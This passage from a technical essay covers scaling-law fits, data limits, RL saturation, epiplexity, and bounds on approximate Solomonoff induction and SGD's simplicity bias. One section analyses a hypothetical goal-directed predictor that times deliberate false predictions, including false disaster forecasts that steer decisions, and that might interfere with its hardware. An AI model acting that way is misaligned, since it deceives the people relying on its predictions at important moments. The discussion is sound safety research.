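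Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same formula to 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a published graph. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.08 + 0.08, or 0.16 nats per token, more than a third below the first estimate. The two fits give similar values for its total loss, 1.94 and 1.97, which is all we can observe, but they divide that total differently between the floor and the reducible loss.

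Two mistakes explain most of the disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the exponents in the published paper, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Their fitting program also stopped before it converged, which made the reported error margins too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

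The choice of fit also affects how strong the case for early stopping looks. The table gives the reducible loss, in nats per token, for three ways of using the same amount of computation.

| Parameters | Tokens | Fit of Hoffmann and colleagues | Fit of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 0.35 | 0.21 |

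The middle option has the lowest predicted loss on both fits. Even with unlimited data, the 7-billion-parameter model would have a reducible loss of 0.18. On the newer fit, that means it could never match the 70-billion-parameter model whose training stopped early. On the older fit, it could match the larger model after training on about 40 trillion tokens, which would take nearly three times as much computation as the larger model used.

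Correcting the mistakes doesn't remove the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted this formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When extrapolated far beyond the observed runs, the fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. Some of the spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

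The formula may also be wrong. A rival formula in *Skaling* (2026) has about a third as much error when extrapolating to larger models on one large set of runs. A standard error for E, such as the 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues report, is calculated assuming the formula is correct, so it understates our uncertainty about the floor.

Hoffmann and colleagues say that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve. Their estimate is an extrapolated floor for one family of networks, trained in one way on one mixture of text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimate a floor of 1.35 for a different family and dataset, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 1.6. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because loss per token also depends on how the text is divided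 into tokens. Neither fit rules out that a different kind of learner would reach a loss below its floor.

### Small models trained for longer

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use also has to pay for running the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), developers now train such models on around 2,000 tokens per parameter. This is called overtraining, which only means training past the point that is best for a fixed training budget.

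For a model with one billion parameters, the newer fit predicts a reducible loss of about 0.71 nats at 20 tokens per parameter, split almost evenly between the model-size and data terms. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, it falls to 0.42 nats, of which 0.36 comes from the model's size. These figures extrapolate beyond the runs used to fit the formula, but they show that at the higher ratio the model has too few parameters and more text would barely help.

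An overtrained small model has thus nearly reached the loss it would have at its size with unlimited data, but it is still far from the limit of unlimited data and model size, with a reducible loss more than twice Chinchilla's.

### Running out of data

The scaling formula assumes a steady supply of new text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year text on the web grows by about 3 percent, while the computation used for pre-training (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text) grows fourfold. They therefore asked how low the loss could go with fixed data and no limit on computation.

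The researchers limited the training text to 200 million tokens. Repeating the text helped at first, but after too many passes the models overfitted, and their loss on new text rose. Making the models larger eventually hurt too. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from this standard method was 3.75 nats per token.

Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Loss now fell steadily as models grew, towards an extrapolated 3.43 for an infinitely large model. They also trained several networks separately and combined their predictions. The extrapolated loss was 3.17 with both the number and the size of the networks going to infinity. They point out that the order of these two limits doesn't matter as long as increasing either quantity lowers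 the loss.

Unlimited computation on the same 200 million tokens therefore leads to a different loss for each training method. Anyone arguing about the model that unlimited computation would produce has to specify the method. Combining networks also brings training a little closer to Solomonoff induction's weighted average, although the method weights the networks equally and averages their scores for each token instead of their probabilities.

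The limiting factor here is data. Kim and colleagues ran experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated the results to unlimited data as well. All their methods approached a loss between 1.89 and 1.96. With only 200 million tokens, even the best method remains more than 1.2 nats above that range, with no limit on computation or model size.

One of their experiments also suggests that the model-size term, A/N^a, may include losses that come from the training method, although it is supposed to describe a perfectly trained network of size N. The best 300-million-parameter network they could train directly had a loss of 3.57. They then combined eight such networks, generated new text from the combination, and trained a fresh network of the same size on a mixture of the generated and original text, which reduced the loss to 3.36. A network of 300 million parameters could evidently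 represent a better solution than direct training had found.

Repeated text needs a different formula, because the original one treats every token as new. Bryant (2026) notes in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the original formula also fails when data are scarce. It cannot represent overfitting, and its predicted loss grows without limit as the dataset shrinks, even though a model that has learned nothing can still achieve a fixed loss by guessing.

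Qin and colleagues keep the formula but convert repeated or paraphrased tokens into an equivalent number of new ones. Each extra pass is worth less than the one before, and the total value of repetition has a ceiling. For a 600-million-parameter model with 20 new tokens per parameter, their fitted constants put the ceiling at about four times the original dataset. For larger models it is lower. They use the result to divide training into regimes according to what is short:

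- In the compute-bound regime, more passes over the same text, or paraphrases of it, still lower the loss.
- In the data-bound regime, the value of repetition has run out and only new text helps.
- In the model-bound regime, neither helps and the model needs more parameters.

Whether extra passes over the same data merely stop helping or do harm depends on the training method. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the scaling law, so that beyond some point another pass raises the predicted loss and the computation is better used on a larger model. Strong weight decay reduced this penalty by about 70 percent, which is consistent with what Kim and colleagues saw. Earlier research, summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), found that about four passes were nearly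 as good as new data and that the gains ended at around 40.

### Reinforcement learning levels off

After pre-training, developers usually train language models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how the results depend on computation, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured the pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

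The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve. If R₀ is the rate at the start, R_max the ceiling and C the computation spent,

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s).

A run has made half of its possible gain when C equals C_mid, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. When s is near 2, a typical value for Khatri and colleagues' best method, a run reaches 90 percent of the gain at three times C_mid and 99 percent at ten times. A run can therefore get much closer to its own ceiling than pre-training gets to its floor. In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor hours, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000.

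But the ceiling depends on the model and the method. In one comparison, it rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the final layer used more precise arithmetic. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the model had been computing slightly different probabilities, which distorted the updates. Larger models, larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling. Changes to other parts of the method mostly affected how quickly a run approached the ceiling. The effects don't simply add up, since the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the improved method was in place.

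A run that has levelled off may still be far from the highest possible reward. At a ceiling of 0.61, 39 percent of attempts still fail. More computation would hardly change this, so the limit in a saturated run comes from the size of the model, the length of its answers or the quality of the training method.

### What a learner with limited computation can extract

Scaling laws describe how much loss remains but not how much a network has learned. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, they pick the one with the smallest sum of its length in bits and its expected log loss on the data. The program's length is the epiplexity of the data, S_T. Its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy,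 H_T, which measures the part of the data that looks random to this learner.

Fair coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every outcome equal probability and no program can do better. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either. Data have high epiplexity when a long program that runs within the time limit predicts them much better than a short one.

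The time limit makes the most difference for pseudorandom data. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time procedure can reliably tell from coin flips. A procedure is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. Finzi and colleagues prove that if these generators exist, their output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any polynomial-time learner.

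Suppose a pseudorandom generator with a 5,000-bit program and a 256-bit seed outputs a million bits. A program of about 5,256 bits prints the whole string, so Solomonoff induction loses at most about that many bits. It can in effect try all 2^256 seeds. A learner that can't do this loses close to a million bits, about as many as random guessing would, and a longer string from the same generator wouldn't help it.

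Putnam's argument used a different sequence for each computable predictor, but here a single generator defeats every fast predictor. The example gives another reason not to equate the floor of a scaling law with the entropy of text. Encrypted strings in a dataset add to the floor for any network we could train, even though a learner with unlimited computation could predict many of them.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method records the loss on each batch of data before the network trains on it, and the estimate is the area between this loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a network's loss is 5 bits per token over the first million tokens, 3 bits over the second million and 2 bits from then on. The area is 3 million plus 1 million bits, so the network has absorbed about 4 million bits of structure.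 If the loss never falls, the estimate is zero. Finzi and colleagues repeat this for different model sizes and training lengths within the computing budget, and keep the combination that needs the fewest bits in total to describe the network and the data.

This method is a heuristic, since it takes the difference between two upper bounds and doesn't guarantee a program that meets the time limit. Their more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the KL divergence between the two networks at each step. This gives an actual encoding of the second network, but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The heuristic's estimates are usually several times larger, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

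The simpler method also works with a scaling formula in place of a measured curve. With unlimited computation, the epiplexity of D tokens is B·D^(1−b)·b/(1−b) nats. For 1.4 trillion tokens, the two Chinchilla fits give roughly 130 billion and 90 billion bits, or 16 and 11 gigabytes. This is 2 or 3 percent of the total information in the text, and the rest is effectively random to the network. The share can be even smaller for images. Finzi and colleagues found that more than 99 percent of the information in one set of small images was random at their computing budget.

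A learner with limited computation may also need a longer program than an ideal one. Finzi and colleagues show this with cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that all update together by a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. The rules are tiny, so a short program can generate the data in every case. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The networks quickly learned to do this under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high, because the networks could learn about larger patterns that move and collide.

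In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that first worked out the rows in between. At small budgets, direct prediction did better, and its epiplexity grew with the budget. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues think such reversals are uncommon in natural data, where they expect more computation to reveal more structure. But in this experiment, the shortest program for the data was too slow to use below that budget, and the best predictor a network could learn was longer and less exact.

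## Do the ideal learner's guarantees survive a small remaining error?

Solomonoff's error bound applies to a learner that computes the weighted average over hypotheses exactly. Trained models always miss that average by some amount. Li and Teng prove that a small miss does only a little damage on average but can do a lot in a particular case.

As before, each training sequence comes from a source, or environment, drawn from a prior, and a perfectly optimised network would predict with the exact Bayesian average, ξ. The trained network, ρ, does worse, but its expected log loss on sequences drawn from the training mix exceeds ξ's by at most η bits. This η is the total for the whole sequence, however long.

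### A small gap in a rare environment

Suppose the network now meets an environment with prior weight w. Its squared error, added up over the whole sequence, is at most

1.1 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ),

where 1.1 is the rounded value of a constant. For the exact average, the corresponding limit is 0.69 · log₂(1/w).

The term η/w arises because η is an average over the training mix, and an environment with weight w makes up only a fraction w of that mix. If the network's whole shortfall fell on that environment, the loss there could be about η/w without raising the average by more than η.

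If η = 0.01 bits and w = 2^(−20), or about one in a million, the exact average has a total squared error of at most 14, while the bound for the trained network is about 11,500. A second formula in the same paper lowers the network's bound to about 7,900, which is still more than 500 times weaker than the bound for the exact average. With binary symbols, these bounds allow the exact average to miss the true probability by 0.1 about 700 times, and the trained network about 400,000 times.

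No better proof could remove the η/w term, because Li and Teng construct predictors that are nearly this bad. With the same numbers, the construction works as follows:

1. Choose an environment that always produces the same binary sequence, and whose opening symbols are so unusual that ξ gives them a probability q of only about one in a million.
2. Build a predictor that copies ξ everywhere except along this sequence. For N steps after the unusual opening, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability.
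3. Work out the cost on the training mix. A sequence from the mix reaches any one of the altered predictions with probability at most q, and each alteration then adds at most one bit of expected log loss. The total is at most qN, so N can be as large as η/q, or about 10,500.
4. Work out the cost in the chosen environment, which reaches every altered prediction with certainty. The correct symbol has probability one and the predictor gives it one half, so each step adds a squared error of ½² + ½² = ½. The total is about 5,200.

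In such an environment, the worst predictor allowed by η = 0.01 therefore has a total error between about 5,200 and 7,900.

For the universal prior, Li and Teng also need environments whose openings have a probability under ξ about as small as the environments' own weights. They use strings of m ones, a zero and m further symbols. There are 2^m such strings, so at least one has no program shorter than m bits. The ones and the zero mark where the string ends, so no string in the set is the beginning of another. A standard theorem then implies that ξ gives each string a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment that outputs the chosen string and then zeros forever has a weight of about 2^(−K) too.

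There are infinitely many environments of this kind. In each, the worst allowed predictor's error grows like η · 2^K, where K is now the complexity of the environment, while the error of the exact average (η = 0) grows at most in proportion to K. The exponential growth occurs for any η above zero, however small, so in the worst case the limit as η goes to zero is singular, meaning that the growth rate changes abruptly at zero.

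All this is a worst case over predictors, not a forecast of what training will produce. The construction puts the whole gap on one sequence. If a network spread the gap evenly over environments, its extra loss on the rare one would be about a hundredth of a bit, the same as on every other. Real networks probably fall in between. A model with too few parameters lowers its average loss most by fitting common patterns, so we should expect some of the remaining error to fall on rare ones. Li and Teng cite experiments on distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The students improved on average but could get worse on under-represented groups.

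### Why the average barely moves

If we draw environments at random from the training prior, the trained network's average squared error exceeds that of ξ by at most 0.69 · η, which is only 0.007 in the example.

The proof uses the fact that the mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any point equals the numbers' variance plus the squared distance from the point to their mean. At each step, ξ's prediction is the mean of the environments' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. Replacing ξ with ρ therefore increases the mean squared distance to the environments' predictions by exactly the squared distance between ξ's and ρ's predictions. Over a sequence from the training mix, these increases total at most 0.69 · η.

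The constructed predictor easily satisfies this limit. Its error of 5,200 occurs in an environment with a weight of about one in a million, so it adds only 0.005 to the average. A test of 10,000 tasks drawn from the same mix would have about a 1 percent chance of including that environment. A good average score therefore doesn't rule out complete failure in a rare environment.

The average result doesn't follow from the bound for single environments. Weighting each environment's bound, η/w, by w gives η, and adding up η over infinitely many environments gives infinity. The bound for one environment assumes that the whole shortfall occurs in that environment, which can't be true of all of them at once.

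The result holds for squared error and log loss but fails for the Hellinger distance. Suppose an environment produces all ones with probability 3/4 and all zeros with probability 1/4. The exact average assigns probability 0.75 to the first symbol being a one, but 0.90 would give a lower average Hellinger error. A predictor that assigns 0.74 has a gap of about 0.0004 bits, yet its average Hellinger error rises by about 0.004, ten times as much. This ratio grows as the gap η shrinks, because the increase in error shrinks only with the square root of η.

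### A different mix of tasks

People rarely use a model on exactly the mix of tasks it was trained on. Suppose that no environment is more than C times as likely in use as in training. Compared with an ideal learner built for the new mix, the trained network's extra squared error is then on average at most

0.69 · ( √(log₂ C) + √(C·η) )².

Setting η = 0.01 gives the following limits. The middle column applies to ξ, which has no gap but still has the old prior.

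| C | Extra error of the exact average | Extra error of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 28 |
| about a million (2^20) | 14 | 7,900 |

In the last row, the new mix can consist entirely of the one-in-a-million environment. Moderate shifts do little harm, because for shifts up to a factor of about 1,000, the change of prior matters at least as much as the network's imperfection. For larger shifts, the product C·η dominates.

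Developers can lower this limit by training more on the rare environment. If they devote 1 percent of training to it, it can be at most 100 times as common in use as in training. The limit then falls from 7,900 to about 9, provided training still gets within 0.01 bits of the new ideal. The same reasoning applies to a whole family of tasks, using the family's total weight. Li and Teng use it to support targeted synthetic data and mixing old training data into later training so that a model doesn't lose earlier abilities.

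They also suggest two changes to the training objective. If the training data carry category labels, developers can minimise the excess loss in the worst category instead of the overall average. The average error within each category then depends on the gap measured in that category, without dividing by the category's weight. Alternatively, developers can minimise the average squared log loss of whole sequences, which penalises rare, very large losses more heavily. The bound then contains the square root of η/w instead of η/w, but η now measures the gap in the new objective, and the bound grows slowly with sequence length.

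More training data and category labels help only if someone has already thought of the rare environment or category. The squared loss doesn't require anyone to identify these in advance, but a rare environment still has to appear in the training mix.

Changing the universal machine also shifts the prior, and approximation makes this old problem worse. Suppose program lengths on two machines never differ by more than 7 bits. Switching machines then adds at most about 10 to the exact learner's average squared error, but for a predictor with η = 0.01 the limit is about 190. If the difference can reach 20 bits, that predictor's limit is more than seven billion, because C can be as large as 4 raised to the difference in bits. The usual reply is that the choice of machine adds at most a constant to the error. This is still formally correct, but the constant may be enormous.

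### Gaps of realistic size

Any large language model's gap over a whole sequence is far larger than a hundredth of a bit. Chinchilla's reducible loss is estimated at 0.23 and 0.36 bits per token in the two published fits. If we treat the estimated floor as ξ's loss, η for a document of 1,000 tokens is between 230 and 360 bits.

The average result is still useful at this scale because it limits the extra squared error to between 0.16 and 0.25 per token, when the largest possible error is 2. But over 1,000 tokens, the bound for a single environment exceeds the largest possible total, 2,000, unless that environment makes up roughly a tenth or more of the training mix. So for almost any specific task, the theorem guarantees nothing about such a model. The model may do very well on the task, but only testing it on that task can show this.

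So far, η has been the gap on the true training mix. Developers can only measure loss on a finite sample, so Li and Teng also consider a network trained on m independent sequences of n symbols each. Part of its gap comes from the network design, because even the best parameters may not match ξ exactly, and part comes from imperfect optimisation. They prove that the probability that the gap exceeds the sum of these two parts by any fixed amount falls exponentially as m grows.

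The expected gap can nevertheless be infinite for every m. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin, and the learner must choose between "always 0" and "1 with probability one quarter". With probability 2^(−m), all m observations are 0 and the learner chooses "always 0". It then gives probability zero to an outcome that happens half the time, so its expected log loss is infinite. Squared error doesn't have this problem because it can't exceed 2 per step. The expected squared error is at most the two parts of the gap plus a term that shrinks exponentially with m.

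The exponential rate can be very slow because it depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For sequences of 20 fair coin tosses, this square is about one in a trillion. With the constants in the proof, the theorem gives no assurance that sampling adds less than 4.5 bits to the gap until the learner has about 800 trillion training sequences. The proof is crude, and a sensible learner would need far fewer. The theorem also covers only sequences of the length used in training, and Li and Teng leave longer ones as an open problem.

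### Induction with limits on time and memory

No computer can calculate the exact average over all programs. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq limits the ideal learner itself and examines what it can still guarantee. For each input in turn, the learner predicts a yes-or-no label and then sees the true one. Its hypotheses are all the programs exactly T bits long, each limited to a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory.

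All these programs start with equal weight, but simple predictors have an advantage. A predictor that needs only 100 bits leaves T − 100 bits free, and every way of filling them gives another copy of the same predictor. Together, the copies hold at least 2^(−100) of the total weight.

The proof of Solomonoff's bound then goes through with one change. For any program μ* that runs within the limits,

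expected log loss of the learner ≤ expected log loss of μ* + length of μ* in bits,

where both losses are totals over any number of labels. Suppose a 10,000-bit program loses half a bit per label. Over a million labels it loses 500,000 bits, and the learner loses at most 510,000. If no efficient program predicts the data well, the bound promises little. Changing the machine adds the length of a translation program, as long as the new machine has somewhat more time and memory.

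The bound doesn't require the inputs to come from a fixed distribution, which is an advantage over theories that assume independent samples from one source. For example, the same bound would cover a learner that classifies photographs of animals taken outdoors and then switches to photographs taken indoors. But the learner keeps receiving correct labels after the switch. It may lose many of its 10,000 bits on the first indoor photographs, before the labels have corrected it, and a network with fixed parameters would get no such correction.

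The limits on time and memory also apply to each program separately, not to the learner, which has to run all of them. Bounded induction is computable, but nobody could carry it out. With T = 300, there are about 2 × 10^90 programs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

If cryptographic pseudorandom generators exist, no polynomial-time learner, including a neural network, can match Bushnaq's guarantee for every short, fast program. When the labels come from the generator in the earlier example, the bounded learner loses only about 5,256 bits in total, because a program with the seed written into it is short and fast. A polynomial-time learner could do little better than guess on the same labels.

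Bushnaq next replaces the programs with the possible parameter settings of a neural network, again starting with equal weight. Choose any setting w* and a tolerance of ε bits. The role of program length now falls to the fraction of all parameter settings whose networks agree with w* to within ε on every possible input. If this fraction is 2^(−V), then over N labels

expected log loss of the learner ≤ expected log loss of w* + V + N·ε.

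If V is one million, ε is 0.001 and there are a billion labels, the learner's total loss exceeds that of w* by at most two million bits, or 0.002 bits per label. A network that many different parameter settings can reproduce has a small V, so it serves the same role as a simple program.

Covering shifts in the inputs requires agreement on every possible input. Singular learning theory, the mathematical theory of Bayesian learning on networks, requires agreement only on average over the training distribution, a weaker condition that more parameter settings meet. How large V is for real networks is still an open question. If agreement required fixing each of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters to one part in a thousand, V would be about 700 billion bits, or half a bit for every token in its training data. That is more than the model's estimated reducible loss. Redundancy among the parameters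 could make V much smaller.

The proofs of both bounds depend on exact Bayesian updating. For a network, this means averaging the predictions of all parameter settings and reweighting the settings after every label. Gradient descent adjusts only one setting, or a few, so the bounds don't apply to it. Bushnaq conjectures that Bayesian updating over network parameters is closely related to induction over programs, but even a proof of that wouldn't extend the bounds to gradient descent.

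Gradient descent may also lose the guarantees even if it comes close to the ideal learner. Li and Teng's theorem covers any weighted average of hypotheses, so we can take Bushnaq's learner as ξ and a trained network as its approximation. If the efficient predictor has a 10,000-bit program, its guaranteed weight is 2^(−10,000). Dividing any achievable η by this weight gives a bound far too large to be useful. The network could therefore do very well on average over the prior and still lose the guarantee for that predictor.

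### Errors at chosen moments

Even when a bound on total error holds, it may not limit the errors that matter. Bushnaq and another commenter debated this in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a 2025 post on whether simulated agents could manipulate a Solomonoff inductor. Bushnaq preferred to reason about induction with cut-offs, because it is computable and keeps the main guarantees. When the other commenter asked how we could know that the programs inside such a learner would generalise well and have no goals of their own, Bushnaq cited the prediction error bounds.

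The commenter replied that the bounds can't rule out a program that has goals and predicts very well almost all the time. Such a program's average error would be well within the limit, and such programs "can time their deliberately-incorrect predictions carefully". The commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post showing how the bounds exclude such a program. Bushnaq pointed again to the bound on total error, which the commenter already knew about and considered irrelevant.

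The commenter is right that the bound doesn't limit when errors happen, but it does restrict such a program quite severely. Suppose an honest predictor has a 10,000-bit program and is always correct and certain. Bushnaq's learner can then lose at most 10,000 bits in total. It loses about 10 bits or more each time it gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand or less, so it can make roughly 1,000 such errors at most. It therefore can't make them frequently or keep repeating the same one. But 1,000 errors in a billion predictions is one in a million, and the bound allows all of them to fall on the most important questions.

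A single dishonest program can make even fewer errors. If it starts with a 30-bit lead over the honest one, three errors of 10 bits each use up the lead. It could extend its lead by predicting ordinary data better. An advantage of a thousandth of a bit per label adds up to 1,000 bits over a million labels, enough for another 100 errors. This works only if no honest program predicts ordinary data equally well. If the same predictor without the deliberate errors has a short program, the bound applies to that program too, and ordinary accuracy no longer gives the dishonest one an advantage. The number of errors it can make then depends on how much longer the honest version is.

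Choosing the moment also takes information. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that moments with short descriptions must eventually become rare, since there are only so many short descriptions. Specifying an arbitrary step among a billion takes about 30 bits. A program that can recognise a good opportunity doesn't need the date, but it must contain the means to recognise one. Even so, according to the post, the danger could last for many years, particularly around important decisions.

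Some false predictions never count towards the total, such as those the commenter mentioned about actions that are unlikely to be chosen. Suppose people ask a predictor what would happen if they carried out a plan, and it falsely predicts disaster. They abandon the plan, so no observation contradicts the prediction, and the program behind it loses no weight. Bushnaq added, as a separate limitation, that programs on real hardware can do more than output predictions and might try to interfere with the machine running them.

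A deployed network has even less protection than Bushnaq's learner, because until someone retrains it, every copy can make the same error.

One response is to make the learner ask for help when it is uncertain. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presents an algorithm by Michael Cohen and colleagues that does this while learning to imitate a human demonstrator. The algorithm limits the probability of bad events that would have been unlikely with the human in charge, so it addresses rare errors directly instead of through a bound on total error. A dishonest program can do harm only where it disagrees with the honest one, and the learner asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. But the learner must treat the honest program as plausible even if it starts with odds of a billion to one against it, and the more hypotheses it treats as plausible, the more often it has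 to ask. The guarantee also assumes a realizable problem, meaning that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses from the beginning.

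## Does gradient descent choose the solution a simplicity prior would choose?

The guarantees discussed so far apply to learners that weigh many hypotheses at once, while gradient descent produces one network. Some arguments predict which of two goals that network will have by comparing how many bits each goal takes to describe. This usually requires assuming that training finds the solution with the shortest description, or at least finds short ones much more often than long ones. Experiments on small networks support the weaker assumption. But gradient descent fails on some problems that very short programs can solve, and on others it finds different solutions from one run to the next.

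### Simple functions take up more room

Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, discuss an argument that gradient descent favors simple functions because more parameter settings compute them. A simple function leaves most of a network's parameters free to take any value, while a complicated function needs particular values for more of them.

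Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each stored in 8 bits. Function A requires exact values for 100 of them, and the other 900 can take any value, so 2^7200 settings compute it. Function B requires exact values for 110, which leaves 2^7120 settings. Choosing all the parameters at random would produce A about 10^24 times as often as B, even though nobody built in a preference for simplicity.

If training worked by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit the data, the result would very probably be a simple function. Gradient descent works quite differently, so we need to check whether it finds the same kind of function.

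### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this check in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained small networks on 10,000 images to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of 100 test images. About 1.3 × 10^30 such functions are compatible with a perfect score in training.

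The researchers trained a million networks from different random starting values, stopped each one as soon as it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They then needed the probability that random parameters would produce each function, given that the parameters fit the training images. They couldn't estimate this by sampling parameters directly, because random parameters almost never fit 10,000 images. Instead, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes random networks exactly when their layers are infinitely wide.

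The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of both, and their probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is small given that the average function has a probability of about 10^(−30). The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement, with more scatter in places, for other network designs, for images of clothing and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that most of the inductive bias exists before training, in how parameters map to functions, and that the training method makes smaller differences.

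This is strong evidence about common outcomes but very weak evidence about rare ones. About 23,000 of the million SGD runs ended in functions that the Gaussian process never produced in its million draws. A million runs also can't measure probabilities far below one in a million, which corresponds to a disadvantage of about 20 bits. If a solution had a 30-bit disadvantage, SGD could find it a thousand times as often as random sampling would and might still not find it once in a million runs. The researchers say they can only conjecture that SGD avoids high-error functions as strongly as random sampling does. The method also can't distinguish training-equivalent models that agree on the 100 test images but differ on others.

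Another comparison in the paper is a reason to be cautious about ideal learners in general. The neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, predicted SGD less well than random sampling, which uses no gradients. Functions that never appeared in ten million draws from the kernel accounted for about a third of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps caused the mismatch.

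### Turning the bias down

Simple functions might generalise well in these experiments for some reason unrelated to their simplicity. To test this, researchers had to vary the strength of the bias towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did so with networks that take seven binary inputs and return one binary output. There are 128 possible input combinations and about 3 × 10^38 functions. The researchers measured a function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated patterns in the list of 128 outputs. They varied the bias by changing the range from which the starting parameters were drawn. For one common type of network, a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions.

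They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on half of the inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the weakly biased networks made many more errors. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, and SGD did not correct this. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.

Even the weakly biased networks gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. A prior has to fall as fast as 2^(−K) to stop complex functions from dominating as a group. If it fell as 2^(−0.9K), each function of complexity 120 would have far less weight than one of complexity 20, but all the functions of complexity 120 together would have about 1,000 times as much weight as all those of complexity 20. In the strongly biased networks, the drop in each function's weight roughly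 cancelled the growth in the number of functions.

The researchers also predicted how complex SGD's solutions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function wrong on a share ε of inputs still fits all m training examples. A function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs, for example, fits 64 random examples about 0.1 percent of the time. They set ε to the error rate of the best functions at each level. The predictions matched the results of 1,000 training runs well for both kinds of network.

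These results make it much harder to dismiss the simplicity bias as a side effect of something else. They also show that changing a network's starting values can remove much of the bias, so we can't assume that every trained network has it. Mingard and colleagues add that SGD may contribute useful biases of its own, and that these probably explain much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4. If they are right, SGD may match random sampling less closely in the models that alignment arguments are about than in the small networks where researchers can measure the match.

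### Simple by which measure?

Sterkenburg replies to this work. It is interesting, and possibly significant, that some networks have a prior resembling a popular compression algorithm and that this prior suits real data. But Sterkenburg sees little use, or even meaning, in treating this prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal prior. Every predictor prefers short descriptions in some code, because we can always construct a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the predictor considers likely. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend the link between modern AI and Solomonoff induction, accept this point about codes.

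The objection is not decisive, because Mingard and colleagues used a standard compressor rather than a complexity measure built to fit their results. Their claim could therefore have turned out false, and other measures gave similar results. They established that certain networks are biased toward functions with repetitive outputs, which is not the same as a bias toward short programs. The output of a pseudorandom generator has a short program, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor cannot compress it. These experiments are therefore not enough to support an argument about which of two goals has the shorter program.

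Bushnaq has stated the suspected link between Bayesian learning on networks and induction over programs as two conjectures, neither of which covers gradient descent.

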